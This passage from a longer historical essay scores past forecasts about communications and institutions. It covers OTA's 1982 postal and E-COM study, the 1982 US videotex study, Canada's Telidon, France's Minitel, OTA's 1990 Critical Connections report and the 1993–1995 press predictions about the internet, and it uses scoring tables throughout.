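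OTA tested its assumptions, but its tests gave a misleading sense of the range of possible outcomes. Its eight variations on the base case each changed one important assumption, and their projections for 2000 ran from 63 to 111 billion pieces. One used faster growth in mail, another delayed all-electronic mail by three years, and another halved the growth of electronic payments. OTA observed that two favourable changes together would raise the total further, but published no such run. Mail grew much faster and electronic rivals arrived much later than OTA had assumed.

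### Postage, service and the postal mandate

OTA thought the postal system depended on first-class mail, which in 1980 covered about $4.2 billion of the Service's $7.6 billion in fixed costs. If first-class volume fell, the Service would still need to staff its post offices and visit every address, so it would have to raise prices or cut service. Higher prices might then drive away more mail. In the base case, first-class postage would need to rise by about 18 per cent above inflation by 2000 to maintain service.

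Growing mail volume made it unnecessary for many years to raise postage faster than inflation. According to USPS, first-class postage stayed roughly constant in real terms from about 1980, so the 18-cent rate of 1981 was equivalent to the 46-cent rate of 2013. Postage rose in real terms after volume had fallen. By July 2025 a stamp cost 78 cents, 70 per cent more than in 2013, while consumer prices had risen by less than 40 per cent.

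The Service's expenses have exceeded its income every year since 2007, by $9.2 billion in 2025. The decline in mail is one cause. Another is a 2006 law that required the Service to pay in advance for its retirees' health care, until Congress repealed the requirement in 2022.

For service cuts, OTA listed the savings from ending Saturday delivery, closing small post offices or delivering only three days a week. The Postal Service tried to end Saturday letter delivery in 2013 but dropped the plan when Congress objected, and in 2022 Congress wrote six-day delivery into law. The number of post offices fell only from 30,242 in 1981 to 26,147 in 2025. The Service saved money mainly by closing sorting plants and delivering mail more slowly. It gave up overnight delivery of ordinary local letters in 2015 and lengthened the time allowed for many long-distance letters in 2021. OTA had noticed that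 long-distance letters were already arriving late more often, but did not propose slower standards as a way to save money.

The Postal Reorganization Act of 1970 required the Service to "bind the Nation together" and to serve places where post offices could not pay for themselves. OTA worried that cuts would hurt people with no electronic alternative. It suggested that the Service might hire private firms to deliver messages electronically in remote areas, or put self-service printers in post offices. It also warned that by the time mail volume fell, most of the opportunities to enter electronic mail would have passed.

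That warning was sound. In 2006, the year mail volume peaked, Congress limited the Service largely to physical letters and packages and barred it from starting new non-postal businesses. By then private companies had long controlled electronic mail.

### E-COM

The Service had its own hybrid system, Electronic Computer-Originated Mail (E-COM), which opened in January 1982. Businesses sent batches of at least 200 letters from their computers over a telecommunications line to one or more of 25 post offices. Postal machines printed the letters, which could be up to two pages long, and put them in E-COM envelopes, and ordinary carriers delivered them. The basic charge was 26 cents, and the Service aimed to deliver within two days.

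The Postal Service took more than three years to get permission. It had planned to hire Western Union to transmit the letters, but telecommunications firms objected that a federal agency could use its monopoly on letters to subsidise a rival business. The Postal Rate Commission, which reviewed new services, removed transmission from the plan and left it to private carriers. The Federal Communications Commission claimed authority over the original plan, and the Justice Department asked a federal court to stop the final version, but the court refused in April 1982.

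E-COM had few advantages for its customers. Ordinary first-class mail already had a two-day delivery standard within 600 miles. Companies could not enclose leaflets or use their own envelopes, and some wanted next-day delivery. The Service printed the customer's account number on the outside of each envelope, even though it was one of two codes needed to use the system.

The rate commission had assumed a capital cost of $7.4 million and 12.5 million letters in the first year. OTA found that the equipment had cost nearly $39 million and that customers sent about 660,000 letters in the first six months. Traffic then grew to about 172,000 letters a week in July. The Service had once projected 230 million letters a year after five years, and a later survey estimated the potential at a billion.

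RCA had forecast a hybrid market of 25 billion messages a year, but OTA advised planning for 7 to 17 billion because RCA seemed to have ignored competition from all-electronic mail. OTA still expected hybrid mail to save tens of thousands of postal jobs. The Postal Service closed E-COM, its hybrid mail service, in September 1985.

OTA's concern about privacy remained relevant after the service ended. Postal officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter, but OTA doubted that the law protected the same message while it travelled over a wire or sat in a computer. It suggested that Congress consider amending the postal or communications laws. In 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which protected electronic mail less strictly than sealed letters, especially after a message had been stored for more than 180 days.

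### Scoring a model that "is not a prediction"

OTA wrote that its study "is not a prediction" of events, a defence that many assessments share. It told readers to look at general trends rather than exact numbers, and noted that the model left out wars, depressions and strikes. It would therefore be unfair to blame OTA for the 88.5 billion. But the peak within ten years and the fall in the 1990s were general trends, and OTA called them clear or likely.

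OTA also wrote that only two developments could radically alter its projections: mail growth 50 or 100 per cent above the historical average, or a significant delay in all-electronic mail and payments. It thought neither very likely, but both happened. Mail grew about 70 per cent faster than its long-run average of 2 per cent, and all-electronic mail and payments were long delayed.

| Institutional shift | What OTA expected | What happened | Score |
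|---|---|---|---|
| Mail goes into lasting decline | Peak by about 1992, below the 1981 level in the 1990s | Peak in 2006, below the 1981 level in 2025 | Wrong timing |
| The postal workforce shrinks | 20 to 25 per cent smaller by 2000 | 35 per cent larger in 2000, with deep cuts in career staff afterwards | Wrong timing |
| Postage rises faster than prices | First-class rates up 18 per cent in real terms by 2000 | Level until about 2013, then a steep rise | Wrong timing |
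| The Service cuts delivery days or many post offices | Possible after 1995 | Six-day delivery survived, and letters became slower instead | Wrong direction |
| Hybrid mail becomes a major postal business | 7 to 17 billion messages a year after 20 years | E-COM closed in 1985 | Wrong direction |
| The Service loses its chance to enter electronic mail | Likely if Congress waited for volume to fall | Private firms took the market | Foreseen |
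| The law protects the privacy of electronic messages | Congress should consider it | Act passed in 1986 | Foreseen, weakly |
| Parcels become central to the Service's finances | No sign of it | About two-fifths of revenue by 2024 | Missed |

We can't test whether a better hybrid service would have softened the later fall, as OTA hoped, because the Service never ran one on that scale. We also can't yet judge whether a large volume of paper mail will continue almost indefinitely, as several studies cited by OTA expected. Americans still received more than 100 billion pieces in 2025.

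## Home information services: the 1982 videotex study

The Office of Technology Assessment's forecast for the mail depended on how soon households would own a screen that could receive messages. Another study that year assessed teletext and videotex, two ways of bringing electronic text into the home. The National Science Foundation paid the Institute for the Future, a private research organisation in California, $250,000 to carry it out. Neither system became common in the United States, but by the late 1990s Americans were using other technologies to do many of the things the study described.

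### Two ways of sending text to a screen

Teletext is a one-way service. A broadcaster sends pages of text in a repeating cycle, using the short gap between television pictures, and a decoder in the home picks out the page the viewer wants when it comes round. More pages mean a longer wait, so a broadcaster could offer only about 150, according to Lockhart's master's thesis, *The Advertiser's Place in the Evolution of Videotex* (Michigan State University, 1983).

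Videotex is a two-way service that connects a terminal or adapted television set to a central computer by telephone line or cable. Users can request pages and send information back, such as an order or a message. The central computer could hold 100,000 pages or more. Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex or teletext?* (1982) reports that some analysts expected costs and regulation to favour teletext at first.

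People used these words loosely, which affects how we score the study. Walton (1982) reports in the Education Week article *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* that the researchers also used "videotex" for "the class of systems which provide electronic information to the home". The World Wide Web fits that broad definition, so by that standard they named the right technology. The narrow definition is fairer, because their adoption figures were for teletext and two-way cable.

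### How the researchers pictured 1998

John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski, Richard Adler, Michael Nyhan and Lawrence Zwimpfer wrote the 314-page final book. According to a list of papers kept by the Institute for the Future, they first produced a background report in May 1981, held a workshop on technical standards and wrote papers on the consumer and business markets. The Institute had already looked at the subject in 1971, when Paul Baran, one of the inventors of the packet switching used by the internet, wrote for it on the demand for two-way home services up to 1990.

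Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues (1982), in *Teletext and videotex in the United States*, combined a market forecast with a scenario. They counted every household with a television or telephone as a possible customer, or more than 98 per cent of American homes. They then described life in the American home in 1998, much of it in the present tense, as if reporting from that year.

Their best estimate was that nearly 40 per cent of households could use teletext by the early 1990s. They also expected two-way cable to grow from 60,000 homes in 1981 to 10 million in 1990, or about one home in nine, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982). They thought the services would be fairly widespread by 1998 and, if not in a family's own home, "probably in a neighbor's home".

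The two nearer forecasts were far too high. No American teletext service reached more than a small share of homes, and two-way cable disappointed again, as it had after the promises of the 1970s. The researchers had expected two-way cable to grow partly because most cable franchises would expire within ten years, which would let cities demand better systems. Two years after the study appeared, the 1984 cable act removed this reason for growth by weakening the cities' position.

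Commercial videotex did no better. By 1985 Keyfax had a few hundred subscribers in Chicago and Viewtron had fewer than 3,000 in Florida, according to MIT Technology Review. The coordination problem that had held back interactive cable also affected videotex. Lockhart adds that advertisers, who could have lowered the price for consumers, would not subsidise a medium with no audience. The advertisers he surveyed mainly wanted it to be in more than 20 per cent of homes. Tydeman and colleagues had also thought the pace of adoption depended on advertisers, but were too hopeful about them.

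The 1982 study's description of 1998 was much closer. About a quarter of Americans were online that year, according to the Pew Research Center, which published a look back at the study. They used personal computers, modems and the internet to exchange messages, look things up and shop.

### News, personal data and information brokers

Pew quotes ten passages from the book and judges that seven describe familiar developments. Several are about institutions. A later reader chose the passages out of interest, so they can't give a success rate for the whole book, but they show which kinds of forecast held up.

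Tydeman and colleagues wrote that publishers could design a news bulletin around the topics a household cared about, and would no longer need to cover a variety of subjects or be objective. PointCast and My Yahoo began offering personal news pages in 1996. Part of the move away from varied, objective coverage was unrelated to home terminals. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission stopped requiring broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues, and partisan talk radio flourished soon afterwards.

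The researchers also warned in 1982 that the systems would send information about occupants' preferences and behaviour out of the home, and they expected privacy to become a more important issue as the services spread. In 1998, the Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that more than 85 per cent collected personal information. Congress passed a law that year to protect children's data online.

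The study imagined information brokers, including people who would find customers the best deal on a used car and "gatekeepers" who would monitor politicians and companies and release what they learned to interested parties. Car-buying websites appeared in 1995. Software did much of the work the researchers had imagined for a new profession, and most of the careers did not develop.

These three forecasts are the clearest historical examples of predicting the right function but the wrong technology. They came true because, once enough people had a connected screen of any kind, firms could start such services without anyone else's agreement.

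### Banks, offices and schools

The researchers wrote that home banking "could dramatically reduce the significance of branch locations" and that economies of scale pointed to national "super banks". The number of American bank branches instead rose from about 40,000 in 1982 to about 60,000 in 1998, and did not begin its long fall until after 2009. National banks arrived before that fall, but mainly because the law changed. In 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines, and in 1998 NationsBank and BankAmerica merged to form a coast-to-coast bank.

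The sentence about branches concerns their significance, however, which could decline while their number grew.

In the 1982 study's scenario for 1998, "much more work is being done in the home than today", especially by programmers, analysts and other people who handle information. According to the census, 2.3 per cent of workers mainly worked at home in 1980 and 3.3 per cent in 2000. The large increase came in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices.

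Baer had already explained the delay by 1984, in *Information Technologies in the Home*. Some earlier forecasters had assumed that petrol prices would keep soaring. Others had assumed that people would give up the office entirely, but most people wanted to work partly at home and partly in the office.

Baer also listed institutional obstacles to working from home. Chicago's zoning rules barred people who practised a profession at home from using its usual electrical equipment, and officials had invoked them against a teacher and his wife who were writing on a home computer. The tax authorities had made it harder to deduct the cost of a home office. Employers worried about control, costs and data security. In October 1983 the main American federation of trade unions called for an early ban on computer work at home, fearing that clerical workers would lose their benefits and earn less than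 the minimum wage.

Tydeman and colleagues expected families to "determine the electronic schooling required for children" and schools to lose some of their role in bringing children up. They foresaw that teachers and education officials might resist, and that the resistance would probably become political. They suggested that the back-to-basics movement of the time might be the first stage of that resistance.

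Public schools had about 39.6 million pupils in 1982 and 46.5 million in 1998. In 1999 parents were teaching about 1.7 per cent of children at home, many for religious reasons or because they disliked the local school. Baer offers a simpler explanation than political resistance, which is that working parents relied on schools for daytime child care, and employers and colleges wanted the certificates schools issued. Few parents were asking for the change the researchers expected teachers to oppose.

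### Referenda and the two-party system

In the study's most ambitious passages, voters would regularly decide routine problems by electronic referendum wherever terminals were nearly universal. They would read candidates' records on screen and vote from home. Citizens could also put together their own lists of candidates, perhaps hundreds of them, and "Videotex might mean the end of the two-party system".

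In November 1998, Republicans and Democrats won all but one seat in the House of Representatives. Jesse Ventura, a former wrestler, became governor of Minnesota for the small Reform Party, with supporters who organised partly by email. His victory shows that networks could help an outsider win, but no lasting third party followed. In most American elections only the candidate with the most votes wins, so people who vote for a small party risk helping the major candidate they like least, even when they are better informed.

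Voting from home reached one state by the date the study forecast, when Oregon's voters chose in 1998 to hold their elections by post. Arizona's Democrats let people vote over the internet in their March 2000 presidential primary, but few other parties or states followed. The country still had no regular electronic referenda by the time nearly all Americans were online.

| Institutional forecast | Wording in the study | What happened | Score |
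|---|---|---|---|
| News selected for each reader | "it is possible" | Personal news pages on the web from 1996 | Right function but wrong technology |
| Household data flows outward | "will" | Most websites collected it by 1998 | Right function but wrong technology |
| Information brokers | "will emerge" | Car-buying and other such sites from 1995 | Right function but wrong technology |
| National "super banks" | "would suggest" | A 1994 law opened the way | Right function but wrong technology |
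| Branches matter less | "could" | More branches until 2009, then fewer | Wrong timing |
| Much more paid work at home | Stated as fact about 1998 | Little change until 2020 | Wrong timing |
| Families direct children's schooling | "will" | Schools kept their role | Wrong direction |
| Regular electronic referenda | Only where terminals are nearly universal | None | Wrong direction |
| End of the two-party system | "might" | Both parties kept their hold | Wrong direction |

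The study's forecasts were most accurate where a company and a customer could act alone. They were least accurate where a change needed a new public rule or the agreement of many people who were content with the existing arrangement. Formal politics is the extreme case, since the people who won under the old rules usually decide whether to replace them. The failure on schools doesn't fit the simpler explanation that the researchers understood commerce but misunderstood politics.

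### How much the conditional wording excuses

Some of these sentences are not firm predictions. A forecaster who says that something "might" happen could mean a one in ten chance, so its failure to happen is hardly evidence against the forecast. The "wrong direction" rating for the claim about the two-party system therefore describes only the outcome and is little evidence about the researchers' judgement. They would likewise have earned little credit if the parties had collapsed.

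The forecast about referenda is hard to score for a different reason. It applies only where nearly everyone has a terminal, and three-quarters of Americans were offline in 1998, so strictly nobody could score it that year. Internet access later came close to meeting the condition, though not through videotex terminals, and the referenda still did not appear. The news forecast is weak because "it is possible" describes what the equipment can do, and a sceptic could say that it was true whether or not any reader ever received such a bulletin.

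Excluding the hedged and conditional claims, four firm ones remain, on personal data, brokers, homework and schooling. Two described the right function, one predicted a change too early, and one predicted a change in the wrong direction. The researchers worded their two boldest political claims cautiously, which suggests they knew these were less certain. Readers could easily miss the caution because the surrounding sentences describe life in 1998 in the present tense.

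### The Canadian study that refused to predict

Canada's Department of Communications had developed its own videotex system, Telidon, and commissioned a study of its social effects. Booth and Wills (1983), in *Telidon Social Impacts Study*, concluded that nobody could predict the effects of a widely adopted technology even twenty years ahead.

They gave several reasons. The first uses of a technology tend to copy those of older ones, so current applications are a poor guide to the important ones. The alphabet and the printing press created entirely new social structures that people at the time could not have anticipated. Forecasters also tend to assume that a technology will keep roughly its present form for ten or twenty years, an assumption that the recent history of microelectronics contradicted.

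They were right about that last assumption. They had also noticed that videotex was spreading slowly compared with personal computers, an early sign that it was the wrong technology to follow. But their conclusion was too strong. Messaging, shopping and banking were on the 1982 lists and became major uses of the web. A forecaster can be wrong about a device and right about how people will use it, if people wanted to do those things before the device existed. Booth and Wills themselves made a good forecast when they wrote that two-way services were likely to have significant transformative effects.

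Their advice on method has lasted better. They wanted assessors to start with an urgent social problem and study the alternatives that institutions would choose among, because technology only sets limits. That approach would have directed the American researchers to zoning boards, school districts and election laws. However, it produced no dated forecasts, so its accuracy can't be compared with the American study's.

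Canada's field trials of Telidon offered little help, partly because most participants were volunteers, often affluent ones. The organisers rarely had a control group, a clear hypothesis or a fixed period for measurement, and many cared more about finding customers than about social effects. Telidon terminals cost $2,000 each, too much for most schools. The government ended its support in 1985.

Others shared these doubts. A report on videotex by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, excluded the social implications from its scope and noted that nobody had evaluated them effectively. The foreword to Sebestyen and Maurer (1983), in *Four Essays on Telematics and Videotex*, published by an international research institute in Austria, calls the spread of videotex "extremely difficult to predict".

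### Minitel, and whether the state made prediction easier

Videotex spread much further in France than in Britain or Germany. From 1984 the French telephone authority, the DGT, gave away small terminals called Minitels, region by region, as a substitute for the printed telephone directory. Schneider, Charon and colleagues (1991), in *The Dynamics of Videotex Development in Britain, France and Germany*, counted more than 5 million subscribers in France, against 250,000 in Germany and about 150,000 in Britain. France had more than 10,000 videotex services by 1989.

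The state also backed videotex in Britain and Germany, so public support alone doesn't explain the difference. The British and German authorities relied on television manufacturers to sell adapted sets, which arrived late and cost too much. The DGT controlled the terminals and gave them away, which solved the coordination problem. Private firms ran most of the services on their own computers, and the DGT put the charges on the telephone bill. Bell Canada later leased a version of the Minitel to its customers for $7.95 a month. The Canadian service had 32,000 members in 1991 and closed in 1994.

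State control did make some things easier to foresee. A single authority decided how many homes would have a terminal, so adoption depended partly on policy. The effect on the press was also visible early, because publishers objected and the government had to bargain with them. The settlement gave newspapers privileged access to the new medium.

French planners did not foresee how people would use Minitel. In 1982 and 1983 French experts widely believed that professional users were the natural market, and within a year they knew they were wrong. The service took off through *messageries*, a use invented by users themselves, who exchanged messages, often with strangers. In June 1985 heavy Minitel traffic crashed the national data network that businesses also used. Two outsiders, Maurer and Sebestyen, had come closer in January 1982, when they imagined a game in which people under cover names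 would meet in a maze, talk and perhaps arrange to meet in real life.

Wide use did not change French political institutions either. In the September 1992 referendum on the Maastricht Treaty, people voted on paper at polling stations, although millions of them had a terminal at home or at work. Coverage was still far from universal, so this is only a partial test of the American forecast.

State backing can also distort forecasts. The British and German authorities needed manufacturers and publishers to believe that everyone else would join, and Schneider and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts were a tool for persuading them. Even the most pessimistic German forecast predicted a million subscribers within a short time. But promotion can't fully explain the excessive optimism, because the American researchers worked for a science agency with no product to sell and also overestimated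 adoption.

The web eventually offered French users more than the Minitel could. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that the national network might hold back new applications, so the Minitel's success had become an obstacle to its successor. The service closed on 30 June 2012, several years before the end of the printed telephone directory, which the DGT had meant the terminals to replace.

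## The early internet: Congress's 1990 assessment and the press predictions of 1993 to 1995

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment returned to the subject of electronic communication in *Critical Connections*, published in January 1990, before the World Wide Web existed. Tim Berners-Lee released the web to the public the following year. American newspapers and magazines filled with predictions about the internet after 1993, when the browser Mosaic made the web easy enough for ordinary people to use.

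### Four realms and their gatekeepers

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce requested the study, and Linda Garcia directed it. Her staff defined the communication infrastructure as the technical facilities and institutional arrangements that support communication, so they studied institutions from the start, whereas Ogburn had started from a list of inventions.

The staff traced effects on business, the democratic process, the production of culture, and the individual, and argued that a gain in one realm could be a loss in another. A network secure enough for banks might be too closed for researchers who want to collaborate. Companies that use computer records to find customers may intrude on people's privacy. Large firms that build their own telephone networks take money from the public one, which everyone else depends on. The staff drew five issues for Congress from such conflicts: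 access, security, compatibility between systems, modernisation, and the division of authority among regulators.

Their chapter on politics centers on the "gatekeeper", a person or group that decides who may use a channel and what passes through it. The medieval church was a gatekeeper, and so was the English printers' guild, which enforced the censorship laws in return for a monopoly. American political parties acted as gatekeepers through their newspapers in the nineteenth century, and the television networks did much of the gatekeeping after 1948.

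The staff thought the gatekeeping role was passing again, this time from the parties, the traditional press and government agencies to political consultants, media advisers, sellers of data and international news broadcasters. The old gatekeepers followed political rules and norms, whereas the new ones followed the market more closely, so access to politics might come to depend on the ability to pay. About 300 companies already sold computer services to campaigns. But the staff thought the parties could still compete, because a party that kept its own voter database and lent candidates its studios could become the cheapest consultant. Both parties built national voter files in the 2000s, and the consultants prospered too.

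Campaigns were also learning to send different messages to different people. Cable television could reach particular neighbourhoods, and it cost as much as a third less per thousand viewers than the networks. The staff warned that voters who heard only what suited them might lose sight of other views and of the national interest.

Computer bulletin boards, which people dialled into to read and leave messages, were the closest thing in the chapter to social media. A man in Colorado Springs was the only citizen at a hearing on a local ordinance to restrict home businesses. He posted the proposed ordinance on his bulletin board, and 175 people came to the next hearing and defeated it. The California State Assembly ran a board with about 1,000 registered users but closed it for lack of money. The staff asked whether such boards should admit everyone, how users would cope with the volume of messages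 and who would set the agenda. Facebook and Twitter later faced all three questions. Like Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1968 question about privacy, they cannot be scored as forecasts.

A more specific option in the staff's long list for Congress was "common-carrier status for critical navigational tools", meaning the guides that help people find what is on a network. Under that rule a search engine would have to serve everyone on equal terms. Congress never adopted it, but in 2022 the European Union passed a law that limits how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, may favour their own services.

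### Privacy, access, security and regulation

The staff noticed that people eager to shop electronically often didn't know that sellers could keep a record of each purchase and use it for marketing or surveillance. The staff were equally concerned about government agencies, which were linking their computers. They thought the links had already created a national database in practice, though nobody had decided to build one. Food stamps and other benefits might soon reach people through electronic cards, which would add to the records. The staff expected pressure for the cards to grow because they could save money and reduce fraud. Congress required them for food stamps in 1996, and every state had them by 2004.

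In one of its firmest statements, the Office of Technology Assessment said that changes in the infrastructure were likely to widen the gap between people who could use information well and people who could not. Its staff thought the obstacle to access was shifting from physical connections to skills and tools for finding information. In 2000 about a third of American adults with household incomes under $30,000 were online, compared with about four-fifths of those above $75,000. By the early 2020s most of that gap had closed.

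Their example for security was a computer fault in November 1985 that stopped the Bank of New York from completing an exchange of government securities and forced it to borrow $24 billion from the Federal Reserve. The staff concluded that failures in private systems would increasingly become public problems, and that government agencies were not organised to deal with them. Ransomware attacks on hospitals and a major petrol pipeline later bore this out.

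The last chapter is about who regulates communications. Federal rules were separate for telephones, cable and broadcasting, but the technologies were merging. The staff imagined telephone companies carrying video. States would then regulate the telephone companies, cities the cable companies and the federal government the broadcast networks, all for the same service. Judge Harold Greene, who supervised the break-up of AT&T, was in effect making national policy because Congress had not. Two presidential boards, in 1951 and 1968, had already proposed a single agency for communication policy.

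Congress ended the judge's role in 1996 but did not create the agency. Instead, federal regulators classified broadband one way in 2002, reversed themselves in 2015, 2017 and 2024, and lost in court in January 2025. About twenty states have passed their own general privacy laws because Congress has not passed one.

### Who would own and pay for the network

The staff picked out three standardisation efforts as especially important. One would turn telephone lines into digital ones, and one would open the telephone companies' networks to rivals. The third was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an international family of standards for exchanging data between computers. The staff were right that computers everywhere would need a common language, but they chose OSI, which was the wrong one. The internet used none of the three efforts and ran on TCP/IP, a simpler set of rules that university and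 military researchers already had working. The federal government itself told its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990 and gave up the requirement in 1995.

The Office of Technology Assessment had covered the research networks in a separate background paper on the federal role in high-performance computing and a national research and education network. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was already paying for the networks' backbone. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) reports that NSF started a programme in 1985 to connect researchers to supercomputers and launched the NSFNET backbone in 1986. Most of the networks that joined were private and set their own rules, so NSF controlled only the backbone. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020) says that until June 1990 every use of the backbone had to support research or scholarship. This kept businesses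 off a network that many of them would soon want to use. Hart, Reed and Bar's *The Building of the Internet* (1992) reports that traffic doubled between May 1990 and May 1991 and again by March 1992.

In 1995 NSF shut down its backbone and commercial carriers took over. One of the assessors' main worries had been that businesses would retreat into private networks and leave the public with a poorer one. Instead, companies used the internet to connect their private networks to each other and to everyone else.

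| Institutional shift | What the staff expected in 1990 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that follow the market control access to political debate | Consultants, data sellers and news broadcasters | Search and social media companies took the largest part | Right function but wrong technology |
| Campaigns tailor messages to small groups | Mainly cable television and direct mail | Cable first, then online advertising | Foreseen, weakly |
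| Sellers collect records of electronic purchases | Many shoppers unaware of it | Widespread by 1998 | Foreseen |
| Access to information becomes more unequal | "Likely" | True for about a decade, then the gap narrowed | Foreseen |
| Welfare benefits move to electronic cards | Growing pressure | Compulsory for food stamps under a 1996 law | Foreseen |
| Regulators' powers overlap and conflict | Worse in future | Repeated disputes over broadband and privacy | Foreseen |
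| Advertisers gain power over the news | Possible if competition for viewers grew much fiercer | Advertisers left the newspapers | Wrong direction |

This is a good record, but the predictions were easier than they look, because consultants, targeted messages and regulatory quarrels were all visible in 1990 and the staff mostly expected more of the same. Their mistake about advertisers is more revealing. They saw the press's problem as a loss of influence, since politicians could bypass it through satellite feeds and cable, but the bigger problem for newspapers was losing money. Newspaper advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $10 billion in 2022, as classified advertisements went to free websites and other advertisers went to Google and Facebook.

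### Collecting 244 predictions

With a grant from the Pew Internet & American Life Project, Book, Frontani and their students at Elon University searched a newspaper database for predictions from 1993 to 1995 about the internet, the "information superhighway" and computer networks. They relied mainly on *The New York Times* and on *Wired*, a magazine launched in 1993 that often hired the visionaries themselves as writers. They also used other newspapers, *Time*, *Newsweek* and *Being Digital* (1995), a book by Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab.

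They recorded who made each of the 244 statements and sorted them by subject. Then they assigned each to one of four types, borrowed from Pool's study of the telephone:

- people will use the internet in a certain way;
- people will use it in a certain way, and society will change as a result;
- wide use of the internet will change society in a certain way;
- anything else.

The internet predictions focused slightly more on uses and slightly less on changes in society than Pool's telephone predictions did. The statements fell into nine themes: the transformation of society, the economy, content, security and privacy, infrastructure, new hardware and software, a smaller world, schools, and the professions.

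Book and Frontani chose not to grade the statements because most were too loosely worded to measure. Their conclusion that the successes "far outweigh what is absent" is therefore only an impression.

The appendix, which prints the statements with their dates, shows other problems. Several statements appear twice, so there may be fewer than 244 distinct ones. Some are older than the period, including the banking predictions, which come from a Florida newspaper of November 1990. The authors present one of these as a forecast of banking on the web, which the public could not yet use. A warning in *Time* that inflated prices for internet companies might end in a crash is dated 4 October 1995, which would make it remarkably early. The date is probably a slip for 1999, when many people were already worried about a bubble. *Time* dates its issues on Mondays, and 4 October was a Monday in 1999 but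 a Wednesday in 1995.

Book and Frontani also found that almost no one in their press sample had foreseen that internet service providers would become important, and no one had foreseen the Postal Service's financial crisis. The OTA, however, had described that crisis in 1982. In 2002, Book and Frontani called companies such as AOL the internet's gatekeepers for most Americans, but AOL's American membership peaked that year, at under 27 million, and people soon reached the internet through their cable or telephone company instead.

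### Schools, copyright, newspapers and government

The appendix has eighteen entries on education and two on political activity. Many of the education entries are about connecting schools to the internet. In 1994 the film-maker George Lucas and Senator Bob Kerrey asked in *Wired* for a telephone line in every classroom. Two years later Congress created a subsidy for such connections, and the share of public school classrooms with internet access rose from 3 per cent in 1994 to 94 per cent in 2005.

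The predictions that connection would change how schools work did less well. Jacques Leslie, writing in *Wired* in 1993, expected it to be a Trojan horse that would quietly rearrange the classroom. American public schools employed more teachers in 2005 than in 1994, and most pupils still learned from one of them in a class. In the most extreme forecast in this group, Book and Frontani quote Daniel Max of *The Guardian* as saying that "there will be no teachers". The fuller text in their appendix shows that he was comparing cyberspace to a school, and that by "teachers" he meant censors, editors and studio executives.

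In 1994 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for freedom online, wrote that lawmakers could not patch, retrofit or expand intellectual property law to cover digital expression. Congress did so in 1998, when it made breaking copy protection illegal and shielded websites from liability if they removed infringing material when asked. Record companies used the older copyright law to shut down Napster, a free music-sharing service, in 2001. Barlow underestimated the industry's power to get new laws, but he correctly predicted that hackers would defeat the technical locks, as they did with DVDs in 1999.

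The novelist Michael Crichton asked in 1993 how newspapers could compete with software that assembled a front page for each reader. By 1995, *Wired* reported, pundits were saying that the internet would kill print. They were closer to the truth than their critics, but none of the four statements under the newspaper heading mentions advertising. Newspapers did lose readers, but a paper could have survived on fewer readers if Craigslist, a free website for small advertisements, and its imitators had not taken its classified advertising. Newspapers' classified revenue fell from nearly $20 billion in 2000 to under $5 billion in 2012.

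Forecasters disagreed most about government. Peter Huber, a telecommunications lawyer, thought computer networks would let the state hand air traffic control and even the monetary system to the private sector. Both remain with the federal government. Negroponte did not believe there would be a "bit police". Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, predicted well because he started from what governments wanted. He wrote in 1995 that foreign governments would look for ways to control the internet once they understood its power. Over the following decade, China built the largest system of control, with filters at the border and rules for domestic companies.

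### Dates, and the people who doubted

A few of the visionaries risked a number and a year.

| Forecast | Who and when | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million users by the end of the decade | Vinton Cerf, who helped to design the internet, 1994 | About 280 million at the end of 1999 | Foreseen |
| A billion users by 2000 | Negroponte, 1995 | About 400 million in 2000, a billion in 2005 | Wrong timing |
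| 5 per cent of retail purchases online by the end of the decade | Dave Chalk, retail expert, 1995 | Under 1 per cent in 2000, 5 per cent in 2012 | Wrong timing |
| 10 per cent of people banking from home by mid-decade | John Russell, banker, 1990 | About 7 per cent of adults in 2000 | Wrong timing |
| Free internet access in almost all public libraries within ten years | David Pescovitz, *Wired*, 1995 | About 99 per cent by 2005 | Foreseen |

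Only the last of these is plainly about an institution changing what it does, and it came true. Libraries already existed to give people free information. They needed money and a telephone line, which the same 1996 subsidy helped to provide, but nobody had to give up power.

The sceptics' judgments were better than their reputation suggests. Tom Forester, a writer on computing and society, argued in 1992 that electronics had not much changed life at home. He pointed out that people had bought microwaves, video recorders, word processors and answering machines, but that home life "remains basically the same". Builders had also put up one automated "home of the future" after another, and consumers had shown little interest. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database records his statement with its date, publication and page.

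That was a fair account of the evidence in 1992, and automated homes stayed a curiosity for another twenty years. But it was a limited guide to the future because most of Forester's appliances worked alone, while the things that later changed domestic life, such as shopping, working and meeting people online, needed households to be connected to each other.

Clifford Stoll's 1995 *Newsweek* essay is the most famous of the doubting pieces. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and no computer network would change the way government works. When Book and Frontani called the doubting journalists wrong in 2002, it was too early to say so about newspapers, which still sold about 55 million copies a day. Stoll is still right about teachers. His claim about government is harder to judge, because Americans now file taxes and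 claim benefits online, but legislatures, courts and agencies have kept their basic form.

Writing in *The New York Times* in 1993, Michael Botein made the best-argued objection. He accepted that fibre-optic networks were coming, likely within twenty years, but said that building them immediately would cost $100 billion to $300 billion, for technology that would soon be out of date. He thought the existing wires, with cheap improvements, could serve almost everyone in the meantime. Americans did go online over telephone and cable lines, and most homes still had no fibre connection two decades later.

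### Officials and visionaries compared

The visionaries covered more kinds of institution, including banks, libraries, record companies, hospitals, schools, newspapers and copyright law. But many of their statements are only predictions that the internet will transform an institution. The Office of Technology Assessment covered fewer kinds, but its staff wrote about the specific bodies and people that do the work in each. These included state utility commissions, the FCC, one particular judge, congressional committees and the cable companies' buying services for campaign advertisements.

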